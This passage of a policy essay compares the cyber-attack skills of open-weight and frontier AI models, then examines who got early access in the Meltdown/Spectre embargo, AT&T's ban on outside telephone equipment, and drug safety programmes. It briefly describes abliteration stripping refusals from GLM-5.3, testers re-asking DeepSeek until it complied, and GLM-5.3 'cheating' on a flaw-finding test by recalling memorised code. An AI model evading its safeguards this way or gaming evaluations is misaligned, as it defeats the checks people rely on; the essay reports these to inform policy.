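The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cyber skills of open-weight and frontier models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them carry out simulated attacks on company networks. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, but only the older Opus 4.5 on the 32-step attack.

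The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate by Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and tested ten security professionals. Epoch AI has a cyber index and a general index that combines many tests. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives Epoch AI's general estimate.

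| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber tasks, timed against human experts | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |

Most of the cyber estimates put the gap at four to seven months. AISI measured six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. On Epoch AI's general index, the gap was slightly wider in May 2026 than the three months found in October 2025. These averages are imprecise. Epoch AI scores the open model Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, but the plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3 includes Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.5.

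AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try hard to get their best performance. Its simulated networks had no active defenders.

A lag of four months means that open models have now reached a level that closed models reached four months ago, not that they will match today's best closed model in four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from a general index on which GLM-5.2 scored 51. GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. AISI warns that its figure can't predict when open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made in April.

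If the usual lag between frontier and open models had held, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November. In June, Andrew Strait, an AISI official, put the gap at five to seven months. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports a warning that open models could soon have similar capabilities. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August.

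### Tests of whether open models can match Mythos

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports the results of Anthropic's own tests of GLM-5.3. On ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview had produced 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

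Both models were tested on the same benchmark with the same number of attempts, so this is a fairly good comparison of how well they exploit flaws. But ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can find flaws, and the flaws it uses are public, so either model's training data may have included them.

In another experiment, GLM-5.3 worked with human researchers to find several unknown flaws in a browser, then combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. That is closer to what Mythos did, but skilled people took part, so it's weaker evidence of what a beginner could do alone. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an attack from two known flaws in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing. Anthropic had given it public information about one of the flaws, which is much easier to work from than millions of lines of code.

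Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes another reason for caution. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the altered code with the original it remembers, but this doesn't work on code that was flawed from the start, because there is no clean original. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models.

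GLM-5.3 also completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. None of these tests shows that GLM-5.3 would have found the flaws Mythos found. A good test would use unpublished flaws, include plenty of sound code to count false alarms, and give each model the same budget and no hints.

Broader measures suggest that GLM-5.3 had not caught up in every respect. Epoch AI's cyber index puts it six to seven months behind, which in August meant January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Closed models had also improved. The Decoder reports that the open model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on cyberattacks in tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

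Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits stayed scarce for about four months after its announcement, and its other cyber skills perhaps longer. Small security firms could not apply for direct access to a Mythos model until October. By then, criminals could download a model about as good as Mythos Preview at writing attacks. The excluded firms could download it too, so withholding that skill from them did less harm than before, but it also protected fewer people.

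### The case for keeping weights closed

A developer loses control of a model once people have downloaded the weights. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities.

Users can also remove safeguards from the weights. One technique, abliteration, makes a model less likely to refuse requests. After Anthropic's researchers abliterated GLM-5.3, it could still do most of its normal work. Attackers may not need to remove the safeguards at all. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's, the testers only had to ask again a few times.

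Supporters of abliterated models say the models help security researchers. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, finds that plausible but says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, "I just don't really buy it." She thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because misuse is so hard to prevent once the models are public.

The best argument for waiting is that a developer can release weights later but can't take them back. For a model that has just made a jump like the one in April, a few months' delay gives people time to repair software and does outsiders comparatively little harm. But the harm can be permanent for some outsiders, such as a start-up that runs out of money before the weights are released.

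### The case for releasing weights

An open model makes its users less dependent on its developer. A hospital can run it on its own computers without sending patient records to the developer. A company can build a product on it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later. They can also study the model's internals, which some safety research requires, including some done by AISI's staff.

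Konwinski argues that safety depends on error correction, as in medicine and aviation, where many people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He thinks a few closed laboratories will miss errors that a larger field would catch. He wants a publicly supported research commons with enough computing power for university scientists to work at the frontier without joining one of those laboratories. His proposal includes access to the most advanced models, but he doesn't ask for openness regardless of the risk, and a laboratory could grant some of that access without publishing its models' weights.

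AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models unless there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Many others besides the developer can take such measures. For example, software companies can fix flaws and banks can block suspicious payments. The essay warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone has to rent essential tools from a few companies.

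The essay also claimed that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. That was a defensible reading of the evidence in August 2025, but it no longer is for cyberattacks. The essay's argument about concentrated power still holds, although open weights can only partly solve that problem. Kapoor and colleagues note that open models are unlikely to reduce the dominance of the companies that supply chips and computing, and that much research also needs the training data, which developers of open models often don't release.

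Both sides could accept developers releasing weights once equally capable models are public. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI approved its open model GPT-OSS in August 2025 partly because it was behind the frontier. The essay objects to this arrangement because open models would always be second best. But the arrangement follows from the marginal-risk method, and outsiders can check whether equally capable models are public. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks, so the risk of cyberattacks would be a fairly weak reason for Anthropic to keep withholding Opus 4.6's weights. Anthropic could instead cite another danger, such as biological weapons, or say that it doesn't want to give away a product, which is an ordinary reason for a company.

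### What the commercial threat implies

Open-weight models threaten the closed developers' business. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic past $65 billion in annual revenue. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run on Opus 4.6 and $46 on GLM-5.2.

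Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the American companies' calls for slower development came at a suspicious time, just as Chinese models were undercutting them. She still believes they have real safety concerns. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, also thinks many of these views are "very genuinely held".

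The commercial threat is a good reason to check the warnings against tests by people with less to gain. Anthropic's claims about GLM-5.3 hold up fairly well, since Irregular and Epoch AI also found that the model could carry out serious attacks. The result was also somewhat awkward for Anthropic, because it showed customers that a cheap competitor could match Mythos Preview in at least one area. Developers of open models have an interest in playing the danger down, so their reassurances need the same checking.

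Even if the warnings are right, a ban on open-weight models would remove the closed developers' cheapest competitors. An American ban would also not delete the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. Law-abiding companies would stop using it and buy a closed model, while criminals would keep their copies. A ban might prevent the release of more dangerous models later, but only if developers in other countries also followed it.

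AI Frontiers suggests a narrower rule that would require developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the results with a body such as AISI, and record why they decided to go ahead. This would give some warning of a dangerous release without assuming that every open model is dangerous. If the rule also applied to closed models, the companies that warn about open models would bear some of the burden, so their support for it would be better evidence of concern about safety than their support for a ban.

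## The Meltdown and Spectre chip flaws: early warning for a few

People who find a flaw in a product usually report it privately to its makers, who prepare fixes, and the public then gets the details and the fixes. *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (Manion, 2018) describes this practice, called coordinated disclosure. The period of secrecy is an embargo. Companies inside it have a head start over companies outside it, much as Glasswing's partners did with Mythos Preview.

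The most contested embargo in computing concerned Meltdown and Spectre, two sets of flaws in the design of modern processors. The flaws let a program read parts of a computer's memory it was not authorized to access, including passwords and encryption keys. The danger was greatest in shared clouds, where one customer's program might read the secrets of another customer on the same machine.

### Who knew, and when

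Three accounts give most of the dates. Intel (2018) is a letter answering questions from a House of Representatives committee. TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018) reports what staff from Google, Microsoft and Red Hat, which sells a version of the Linux operating system, said at a security conference. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) describes a discussion among open-source developers, some of whom had been left out of the early warning.

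| Date | Who learned of the flaws |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | The chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Mid-July | Google's own incident-response team |
| Around late October | Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of that system |
| End of November | Red Hat |
| Around Christmas | FreeBSD and related operating-system projects |
| 3 January 2018 | The public, smaller cloud companies and the federal response team US-CERT |

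Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, was among those who discovered Meltdown and Spectre. It normally gives companies 90 days before it publishes. This time it consulted the companies working on fixes and extended the deadline to 9 January, 222 days after the first report. Google's response team learned of the flaws late because the chip makers wrongly assumed that Project Zero had told its colleagues.

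According to the House committee's letter to the companies, quoted by Defense Daily, fewer than ten companies were included in the original June disclosure. Intel later told certain customers, including computer manufacturers and cloud providers, who had to keep the information confidential until 9 January. Intel's letter does not name these customers or say when it told each one. DatacenterDynamics reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had known about the flaws for months.

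The secret came out six days early. Developers had been working on some of the Meltdown fixes in public, under a cover story. Outsiders noticed that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, was accepting changes that slowed computers down, which he normally blocks.

US-CERT learned of the flaws from the news, as did CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated disclosures for 30 years and where Manion worked. Senators wrote to 12 technology companies, and only IBM reported contacting the US government before 3 January, according to MeriTalk (2018). Intel said it had planned to brief governments before 9 January.

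Some Chinese companies knew earlier because they were Intel's customers. Senator Bill Nelson called this "totally unacceptable" (Bay News 9, 2018). Witnesses at a Senate hearing thought those companies had probably told Chinese officials, according to Nextgov's *The Chinese Government Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs*. Manion thought the companies should have told the US government sooner, but accepted that it is hard to say which governments should hear first, since governments are both customers and regulators. Microsoft had a programme that warned approved governments five days before publication, but the news leaked six days early, so that warning would have come a day late.

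### How the excluded providers caught up

An executive at Scaleway, a French hosting company, contacted two competitors, Packet and OVH, and they set up a shared Slack channel. Linode, DigitalOcean and Vultr joined, followed by Exoscale, Nexcess and prgmr.com. The companies passed on fixes as they came out and compared what the chip makers had told each of them. Packet's head of engineering said the channel had replaced "a painfully slow game of telephone". Within days, Amazon's cloud division and members of the Red Hat and Ubuntu teams had also joined.

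Exoscale's *Update on Spectre and Meltdown mitigations* blames Intel's poor communication for leaving nearly every provider unable to prepare. DigitalOcean told customers on 3 January that Intel's "strict embargo" had limited its understanding of the potential impact, according to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*. A smaller company, Divio, shut off many functions and ran its customers' sites in read-only mode.

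### Secrecy was justified, but the choice of insiders was not

Publishing the flaws in June would have alerted attackers months before anybody had a fix. Kees Cook, a Google engineer who works on Linux security, defended the embargo on those grounds. It had held for six months and broken six days early, and he thought the real failure was the choice of who got notice. The hardware designer Andrew Huang argued instead that governments with good spies had probably learned of the flaws as soon as the insiders did, so an open effort would have produced better fixes. He may be right about the spies, but publishing in June would also have alerted ordinary criminals.

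None of this explains why Amazon knew and DigitalOcean didn't. Intel said that it told only companies that could help, and that telling more would have increased the risk of a leak without speeding up the fixes. That is reasonable for writing a fix, which only a few companies could do. But cloud companies also have to test the fix and install it on thousands of machines, and a small company can use advance notice for this just as well as a large one. *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2018) quotes a letter in which the chairmen of the Senate and House committees similarly wrote that late notice to companies that need to test patches extensively can significantly increase the risk.

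FreeBSD had an even stronger claim to early warning. Matt Linton of Google said the company's criteria for whom to tell included people who maintain operating systems. FreeBSD's developers maintain one, and only they could fix it, yet they learned of the flaws nearly seven months after Intel did.

The chip makers also had no good reason to assume that small companies would leak the secret. The Xen Project, which develops open-source software that lets one computer run many virtual machines, has a list of organisations that it tells about flaws early. The change history in its *Security policy* shows that Linode and prgmr.com were both on the list in January 2018, so the project was already trusting these small companies with embargoed flaws.

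Each extra company adds some risk. If 50 companies each have a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is about 39%, and adding six more raises it to 43%. The increase would be smaller if the six joined two weeks before publication, because they would have less time to leak. Eric Doerr of Microsoft said thousands of people were already working on the problem. Manion's centre routinely tells more organisations than the chip makers did, and he knew of only a few resulting leaks in tens of thousands of cases. He called the process "reasonably successful" overall, but said it arguably put too much weight on preventing leaks.

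The chip makers probably didn't mean to hurt small cloud companies, which also buy their chips. Linton said the chip makers decided whom to tell. Google and Microsoft, which did compete with the excluded providers, had less say. Both Linton and Red Hat's Christopher Robinson said they had pushed to include more organisations. Benno Rice, a FreeBSD developer, saw no malice in his project's late notice. Most likely, frightened companies told the people they already dealt with, which favours large customers even if nobody intends it.

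### What the exclusion cost

The clearest harm was delay. *Information regarding Spectre and Meltdown*, by CloudAMQP, a company that used many clouds, lists Amazon and Google as having patched their machines without interrupting customers, and DigitalOcean and Rackspace as not yet patched. DigitalOcean finished testing on 26 January, according to ServerPilot's *Cloud providers rebooting for Meltdown and Spectre mitigations*. On 8 February, Linode (2018) reported that it had protected its main type of host against Meltdown but was still working on Spectre. Customers of these companies therefore waited roughly three to five weeks longer than customers of the largest clouds.

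Advance notice accounts for only part of that gap. Amazon and Google also had far larger engineering teams, and ServerPilot blames slow responses from Intel and AMD. Intel's first updates made computers unstable, and one Microsoft update for Windows 7 accidentally let any user take complete control of the machine. A company that waited may have avoided some of the problems with these early fixes.

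Secrecy also made some of the fixes worse. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, said that the Spectre patches were in poor shape when the embargo broke and that some didn't fix what they were supposed to. Before then, developers couldn't discuss the patches in public, because merely mentioning the processor feature involved would have revealed the flaw. Robinson had to argue for bringing in other Linux companies, which then helped write the fixes.

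It is not known whether anyone was attacked because of the delay. Intel said that when it learned of the flaws, there was no sign that attackers were using them. Corbet had heard rumours that the flaws were for sale before publication. An attack of this kind only reads memory, so a victim might never notice it.

There is even less evidence of harm to competition. Corbet thought that warning only the largest cloud companies would put the others at a disadvantage. Google's *Answering your questions about “Meltdown” and “Spectre”* told customers that public cloud users were in many respects "better-protected" than those of traditional data centres. It credited the scale and automation of large cloud providers, which is fair, but Google had also known about the flaws for months. Jessie Frazelle, a Microsoft engineer, pointed out that newer software made it easy to change cloud companies, but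 did not know of anyone who had. The excluded companies published no figures for lost customers.

The chip makers also didn't publish a full list of whom they told and when. Such a list would help to show whether the insiders gained business. Three weeks after the flaws became public, some people at Corbet's conference said they still weren't allowed to name them.

### Rules for sharing a secret

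Some of the best rules for embargoes are older than Meltdown. The security project Openwall runs a private mailing list for organisations that distribute Linux. Openwall (2012) capped embargoes there at 14 days, or up to 19 to avoid publishing at a weekend. Openwall (2017) published its membership criteria nearly four weeks after the chip makers were warned. Members must serve users outside their own organisation and have at least a year's public record of fixing flaws promptly. Openwall discusses applications in public.

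The current rules, in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, cap embargoes at 14 days. Members may use what they learn only to fix the flaw for their own users and, in rare extreme cases, to protect the systems those users depend on most. They may not tell customers or the rest of their company. Amazon, for example, belongs to the list because it makes a version of Linux, but it may not pass a warning to its sales staff.

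Members don't always keep to the limit. Openwall (2026) counts 139 embargoed reports from January to October 2026, with a median embargo of just under a week. The longest lasted almost 58 days, and in five of the ten months at least one ran past 17 days. Solar Designer, who runs the list, admits in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* (2023) that two weeks may be too short for many processor flaws and is glad that hardly anyone brought those to the list. A 14-day cap would probably have been too short for Meltdown in June, but it would have been long enough to warn providers at the end.

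Cloud companies gain more from early notice than software sellers do, because they can install a fix immediately and protect their own customers while competitors remain exposed. In 2013 Xen changed eligibility for early notice from "large" to "public" hosting providers. Xen Project's *Security vulnerability disclosure process accepted* says that any such provider may be eligible "regardless of your size". The next year some members installed a fix during an embargo while others believed that the rules forbade it. Tim Deegan, who worked on Xen, reluctantly agreed that every member should be allowed to install fixes during an embargo.

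Xen now normally lets members install fixes early, but they can tell customers only that a problem exists, its reference number and when the details will be published. Xen limits members' commercial advantage by admitting small competitors, whereas Openwall does so by restricting use. Xen also publishes its member list, hears appeals from rejected applicants and discloses controversial decisions after each embargo. Once members have been told, only Xen's security team can change the publication date, so members can't press the discoverer for a longer head start.

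Meltdown's main legacy in Linux was a separate process for hardware flaws. A speaker at the 2019 Kernel Recipes developers' conference complained that lawyers had controlled disclosure and that their standard non-disclosure agreements were unworkable because the kernel community is not a formal body that can sign one. Developers now follow a memorandum of understanding instead. The process also has a published list of security officers and strict rules for the experts they bring in. These changes make it easier to reach the right engineers, but they don't entitle a small cloud company to a warning.

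### A warning compared with a tool

Intel had about seven months' notice of Meltdown, and Glasswing's partners had Mythos for about six months before outsiders could apply for direct access. But the partners' advantage was much broader. A warning concerns one flaw and has little value once a company has repaired that flaw. With a model, a company can keep finding new flaws, test its whole network and, since August, build the model into products it sells. Openwall's rule would forbid using a warning in products for sale. Applied to a model, the rule would keep partners from selling an advantage that competitors couldn't buy, but it would also deprive hospitals of some useful security products.

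An embargo also ends for everyone on the same day. Openwall requires whoever reported a flaw to publish enough detail for non-members to fix it, whereas Glasswing's partners could choose what to share even after Anthropic loosened their confidentiality terms. Restrictions on a model have no equivalent end date, so its developer has to decide when wider access is safe, and decide again for each new version.

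AI is also weakening the case for embargoes. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes a discussion in which the open-source maintainer Jeremy Stanley was tempted to assume that if someone had found a flaw with a language model, others could easily find it too, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. Coopersmith noted that maintainers of Linux and of several internet address servers seemed to agree. If they are right, a long embargo mostly keeps the flaw from defenders, because attackers with a similar model can find it themselves.

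## The telephone monopoly's ban on outside equipment

Like the chip makers, who kept smaller companies waiting for about seven months, American telephone companies said they were preventing harm when they kept other firms' equipment off their lines for more than half a century. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and the local companies it controlled were known as the Bell System. From 1911 their rules prohibited customers from attaching anything the telephone company had not supplied or specifically authorised. According to the website History of Computer Communications, the companies applied this even to a plastic cover on the directory in a public phone booth.

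The telephone companies included the rule in their tariffs, the charges and conditions they filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and they could cut off a customer who broke it. AT&T also owned Western Electric, which made telephone equipment, so a rule that protected the network also protected AT&T's equipment business.

### A cup on the mouthpiece

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby couldn't overhear the speaker. It went on sale in 1921, and more than 125,000 went into use. The telephone companies told sellers and customers that the tariffs prohibited it, and some distributors stopped selling it. The manufacturer complained to the FCC in December 1948. The FCC took seven years to reject the complaint, including more than four after it heard final arguments.

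The manufacturer appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court's ruling, *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle v. United States of America* (1956), shows how little harm the FCC had found. The companies' only claim of a physical effect was that the clumsy cup would leave more telephones off the hook, which the FCC itself considered mostly conjecture. The only other harm was that a speaker who pressed the cup tightly to the face sounded quieter and somewhat distorted to the listener. The companies did not object to customers seeking privacy but said they should cup a hand around the mouthpiece and speak softly, although this muffles the voice in much the same way.

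The court ruled for the manufacturer, finding that the cup affected nobody outside the conversation and that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". Under this rule, a telephone company could still ban a device that harmed other people's calls, but it couldn't ban one merely because its owner might sound worse.

The court also thought it inherently unfair that telephone companies could sell equipment until the FCC stopped them, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission. This gave the telephone companies a large advantage, because the FCC took seven years to decide.

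### The Carterfone

In 1957 the FCC ordered AT&T to stop banning harmless devices. AT&T's revised tariff allowed some, but still barred any device that joined a telephone line to another communications system. Two years later a Texas inventor, Thomas Carter, began selling such a device, the Carterfone. An operator placed a telephone handset in its cradle, and it passed the conversation to a two-way radio, so that someone on an oil rig could talk to someone on an ordinary telephone. The Carterfone had no wired connection to the telephone line. AT&T threatened to suspend service on lines that used it, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*.

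Carter sued under antitrust law, and the court asked the FCC to decide whether the tariff was reasonable. According to Peter Temin, the FCC insisted that AT&T explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage the network, not just how it might inconvenience its users. The hearing examiner found the device harmless but would have kept the general ban because he feared serious harm from other devices. He also excused the companies' past conduct, largely because they had not known that the Carterfone was harmless.

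The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) found the ban unreasonable because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. It also rejected the companies' excuse that they did not know whether the Carterfone caused harm, since they had barred it without regard to its effect. This suggests that preventing damage was not their main concern, because otherwise they would have wanted to know whether the device caused any.

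AT&T had argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the system. It said that if customers connected other firms' equipment, responsibility for making everything work would be divided, and outside manufacturers would resist network improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC answered that the telephone companies could set reasonable technical standards and revise them as the network improved. Owners of outdated devices would have to rebuild them or stop using them. This answer deals well with obsolescence but less well with divided responsibility, because a customer with a crackling line might still not know whom to call.

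### A box that only the telephone company supplied

AT&T's new tariffs, which took effect in January 1969, allowed customers to connect their own equipment, but if they wired it to the line, the connection had to go through a protective coupler that the telephone company supplied. AT&T also reserved dialling and the other signals that control the network for its own equipment, which ruled out most telephones made by anyone else. The tariffs made exceptions for NASA, the armed forces, and some railway, pipeline and power companies.

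The FCC's *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. (A.T.&T.) "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968) let the tariffs take effect without approving them. The FCC read its Carterfone decision as covering devices added to the telephone system, not replacements for parts of it, and planned informal technical conferences to settle the rest. Eight months later, none had taken place, and customers were complaining that couplers were hard to get. The Justice Department asked for a formal investigation, but the FCC refused in *American Telephone & Telegraph Co. "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1969). Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented, arguing that a regulator that is slow to authorise a new competitor gives the established companies time to adapt.

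The coupler raised rivals' costs in the way Salop and Scheffman later described. Higdon (1992), an angry customer, recalls in *Exactly What Was Carterfone?* that connecting an answering machine at home cost $100 for installation and $5.50 a month, or $166 in the first year. AT&T maintained that it charged only what couplers cost to provide, but even if that was true, the expense fell on people who bought from its competitors.

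The lawsuit *Essential Communications Systems Inc v. American Telephone & Telegraph Company* concerned the Code-a-Phone, an answering machine whose manufacturer supplied both Essential, a small distributor, and New Jersey Bell. Essential alleged that its customers had to lease a coupler that the network did not need. If New Jersey Bell's customers could connect the same machine without a coupler, the requirement depended on who sold the machine rather than on its effect on the line.

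### The hazards were real

The FCC also asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers of connecting outside equipment. The academy's expert panel heard from telephone companies, manufacturers and users. The panel's report, *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), concluded that uncontrolled connection could harm people, property and the network.

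The most serious danger was to the people who maintained the lines. They worked with bare hands among hundreds of live wires, because the wires were too fine to splice in rubber gloves. A badly made device could put 110-volt household current on a wire, and the protective equipment on telephone lines usually didn't respond to that voltage. *Transmission and Protection Considerations*, the panel's chapter on these hazards, published by National Academies Press, also explains how one customer could spoil other people's calls. Long-distance systems carried many calls through shared amplifiers, so a signal that was too strong added noise to the other calls. Businesses sending computer data had a reason to send such signals, which people making voice calls did not, because a stronger signal reduced errors in their data.

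AT&T was therefore right that some equipment could do damage, and the network had no filters to stop it. The panel considered couplers acceptable protection, although it found some complicated, only marginally effective and liable to make service worse. AT&T blamed these faults on how quickly it had introduced the couplers.

But the panel found it equally acceptable for an authorised body to certify equipment against published standards, provided that certified technicians installed and maintained it. The panel did not trust manufacturers to certify their own products. It also found no good reason to exempt whole classes of users. That finding is hard to reconcile with the exceptions in AT&T's tariff.

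### From "trust our equipment" to "meet this test"

The FCC chose standards, and in 1975 it adopted a registration programme that became Part 68 of its rules. To replace AT&T's judgement with a test, engineers had to define each harm, find something they could measure at the connection, and then set a limit. AT&T's tariff had already set limits for signals, and the panel had found them technically sound.

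| Harm | How a device could cause it | What a tester can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock to line workers | A fault puts household current on the line | Voltage at the connection |
| Noise on other people's calls | The signal is too strong | Average power over three seconds |
| Calls cut off or wrongly billed | A tone resembles the network's own control signal | Power at 2,450 to 2,750 hertz, compared with lower frequencies |
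| Interference between lines in one cable | The device upsets the electrical balance of the two wires | Balance between the wires |

The power limit shows how engineers turned a general worry into a number. They measured power in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt. Long-distance systems carried signals most clearly when each channel averaged −16 dBm. Since some channels were always idle and people usually take turns to speak, the engineers could allow each user 3 decibels more. Another decibel disappeared between the local exchange and the point where they had defined the limit. The most that a signal could measure at the exchange was therefore

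−16 + 3 + 1 = −12 dBm, or about 0.06 milliwatts.

Any competent laboratory could check this without knowing who had made the device or trusting them.

Under the FCC's programme, a manufacturer registered each model once, and customers could then connect it without a coupler. The telephone companies' own new equipment had to meet the same standards, though the FCC exempted nearly everything they already had in use. Anyone who found registration too burdensome could keep using couplers. The panel had recommended that standards cover only protection of the network, not how well a device worked for its owner, much as the court had reasoned about the Hush-A-Phone.

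Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the programme in court and lost in the Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). By then their main objection was financial. They said that high charges for business equipment kept home service cheap, and that competition would end this. An association of state regulators estimated that consumers would pay $360 million to $740 million more a year by 1980. The majority replied that customers had been free to buy from competitors since 1969, and that if AT&T really priced couplers at cost, the company would lose nothing by giving them up.

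Judge Widener, dissenting, thought this unrealistic. He pointed out that few people would buy a telephone if they had to rent a coupler for it, so it was no surprise that the companies had not yet lost revenue. He was probably right, but his argument also implies that the coupler requirement had been holding back competition, whether or not it improved safety.

He also objected to testing AT&T's own equipment, which had been on the lines for about a hundred years. He saw such testing as a way to promote competition rather than safety. It probably did both. A faulty telephone can harm a line worker regardless of who made it, and a company that has to pass its own test has less reason to make the test needlessly hard.

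### What happened once the network was open

Outside equipment does not seem to have caused the feared damage, although the best evidence is indirect. In 2000 the FCC handed the technical standards to an industry body and let manufacturers declare that their own equipment complied, which the 1970 panel had warned against. The FCC is unlikely to have relaxed its rules this way if it had seen outside equipment do much damage. But the apparent lack of damage does not show that the original fears were groundless, because the standards may have prevented it.

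Competition grew, and customers could buy telephones, answering machines and modems in ordinary shops and plug them in. Registration was part of the reason, but the break-up of the Bell System in 1984 also helped, because it separated the local telephone companies from AT&T's equipment business.

The coupler requirement went before a jury in *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*. Litton, a competing equipment supplier, argued that AT&T had opposed certification standards in bad faith. The jury found for Litton, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 1983. AT&T could therefore lose over how it had used the safety argument, even if the hazards were real.

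### The same argument about repairs

Manufacturers still cite safety as a reason to keep other firms away from their products. Some refuse to sell parts, manuals or diagnostic software to independent repair shops, arguing, for example, that a careless repairer could puncture a lithium-ion battery and start a fire. The Federal Trade Commission examined such claims in *Nixing the Fix*, a report to Congress in May 2021. The report drew on a public workshop, written comments and research that the agency had invited from manufacturers, repairers and others.

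The commission found "scant evidence" for the manufacturers' justifications. It accepted that batteries can be dangerous, but manufacturers had not supplied data showing that independent repairs led to more injuries than authorised ones. The commission did not count injuries itself, so its finding doesn't prove that independent repair is equally safe. But manufacturers hear about accidents involving their products and had a strong incentive to produce any figures that supported their case. Withholding manuals that explain how to remove a battery safely also makes repairs more dangerous.

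### Where the comparison with AI fails

Part 68 worked because a telephone can harm the network in only a few ways, and a laboratory can measure all of them before anyone plugs the telephone in. Its limit on signal power also works equally well whether a business turns up its signal deliberately or by accident.

Nobody can write a similar limit for a general AI model, because the harm depends on what users do with its answers, and the range of uses is open-ended. A telephone that passes its test will behave in much the same way until it breaks, but users may find a jailbreak weeks after a model has passed every test its developer could think of. Mistakes with a model are also harder to undo than mistakes with a telephone, because the telephone company could disconnect a faulty one.

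Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program tests applicants instead, but its conditions show only that a firm exists and is competent, not what it intends.

The telephone approach fits narrow products better, such as Claude Security, whose customers can't instruct the model. Testers could spend weeks trying to get attack code out of such a product and do the same with a competitor's version. Anthropic already reviews security firms' products one at a time, so it could come closer to Part 68 by publishing the test and putting Claude Security through it too.

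## Drug safety programmes used against generic manufacturers

Once published standards had replaced AT&T's ban, a competitor could build and register a telephone without AT&T's help. A company that makes generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing ones, however, has to buy samples of the original, or brand, drug from its rival to show that its copy works the same way. In the United States, some brand companies refused to sell samples, citing a safety programme that the government required.

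### A drug too dangerous to sell normally

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, doctors in many countries gave thalidomide to pregnant women as a sedative and for morning sickness. Thousands of their babies were born with missing or shortened limbs. Researchers later found that the drug helps treat a painful complication of leprosy and multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The American company Celgene began selling it as Thalomid in 1998, and in 2005 launched a chemically similar drug, lenalidomide, as Revlimid.

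A ban would deprive cancer patients of a useful drug, but if pharmacies dispensed it like an ordinary painkiller, some pregnant women would take it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore allows its sale only under a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme that the drug company must run. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to require these programmes.

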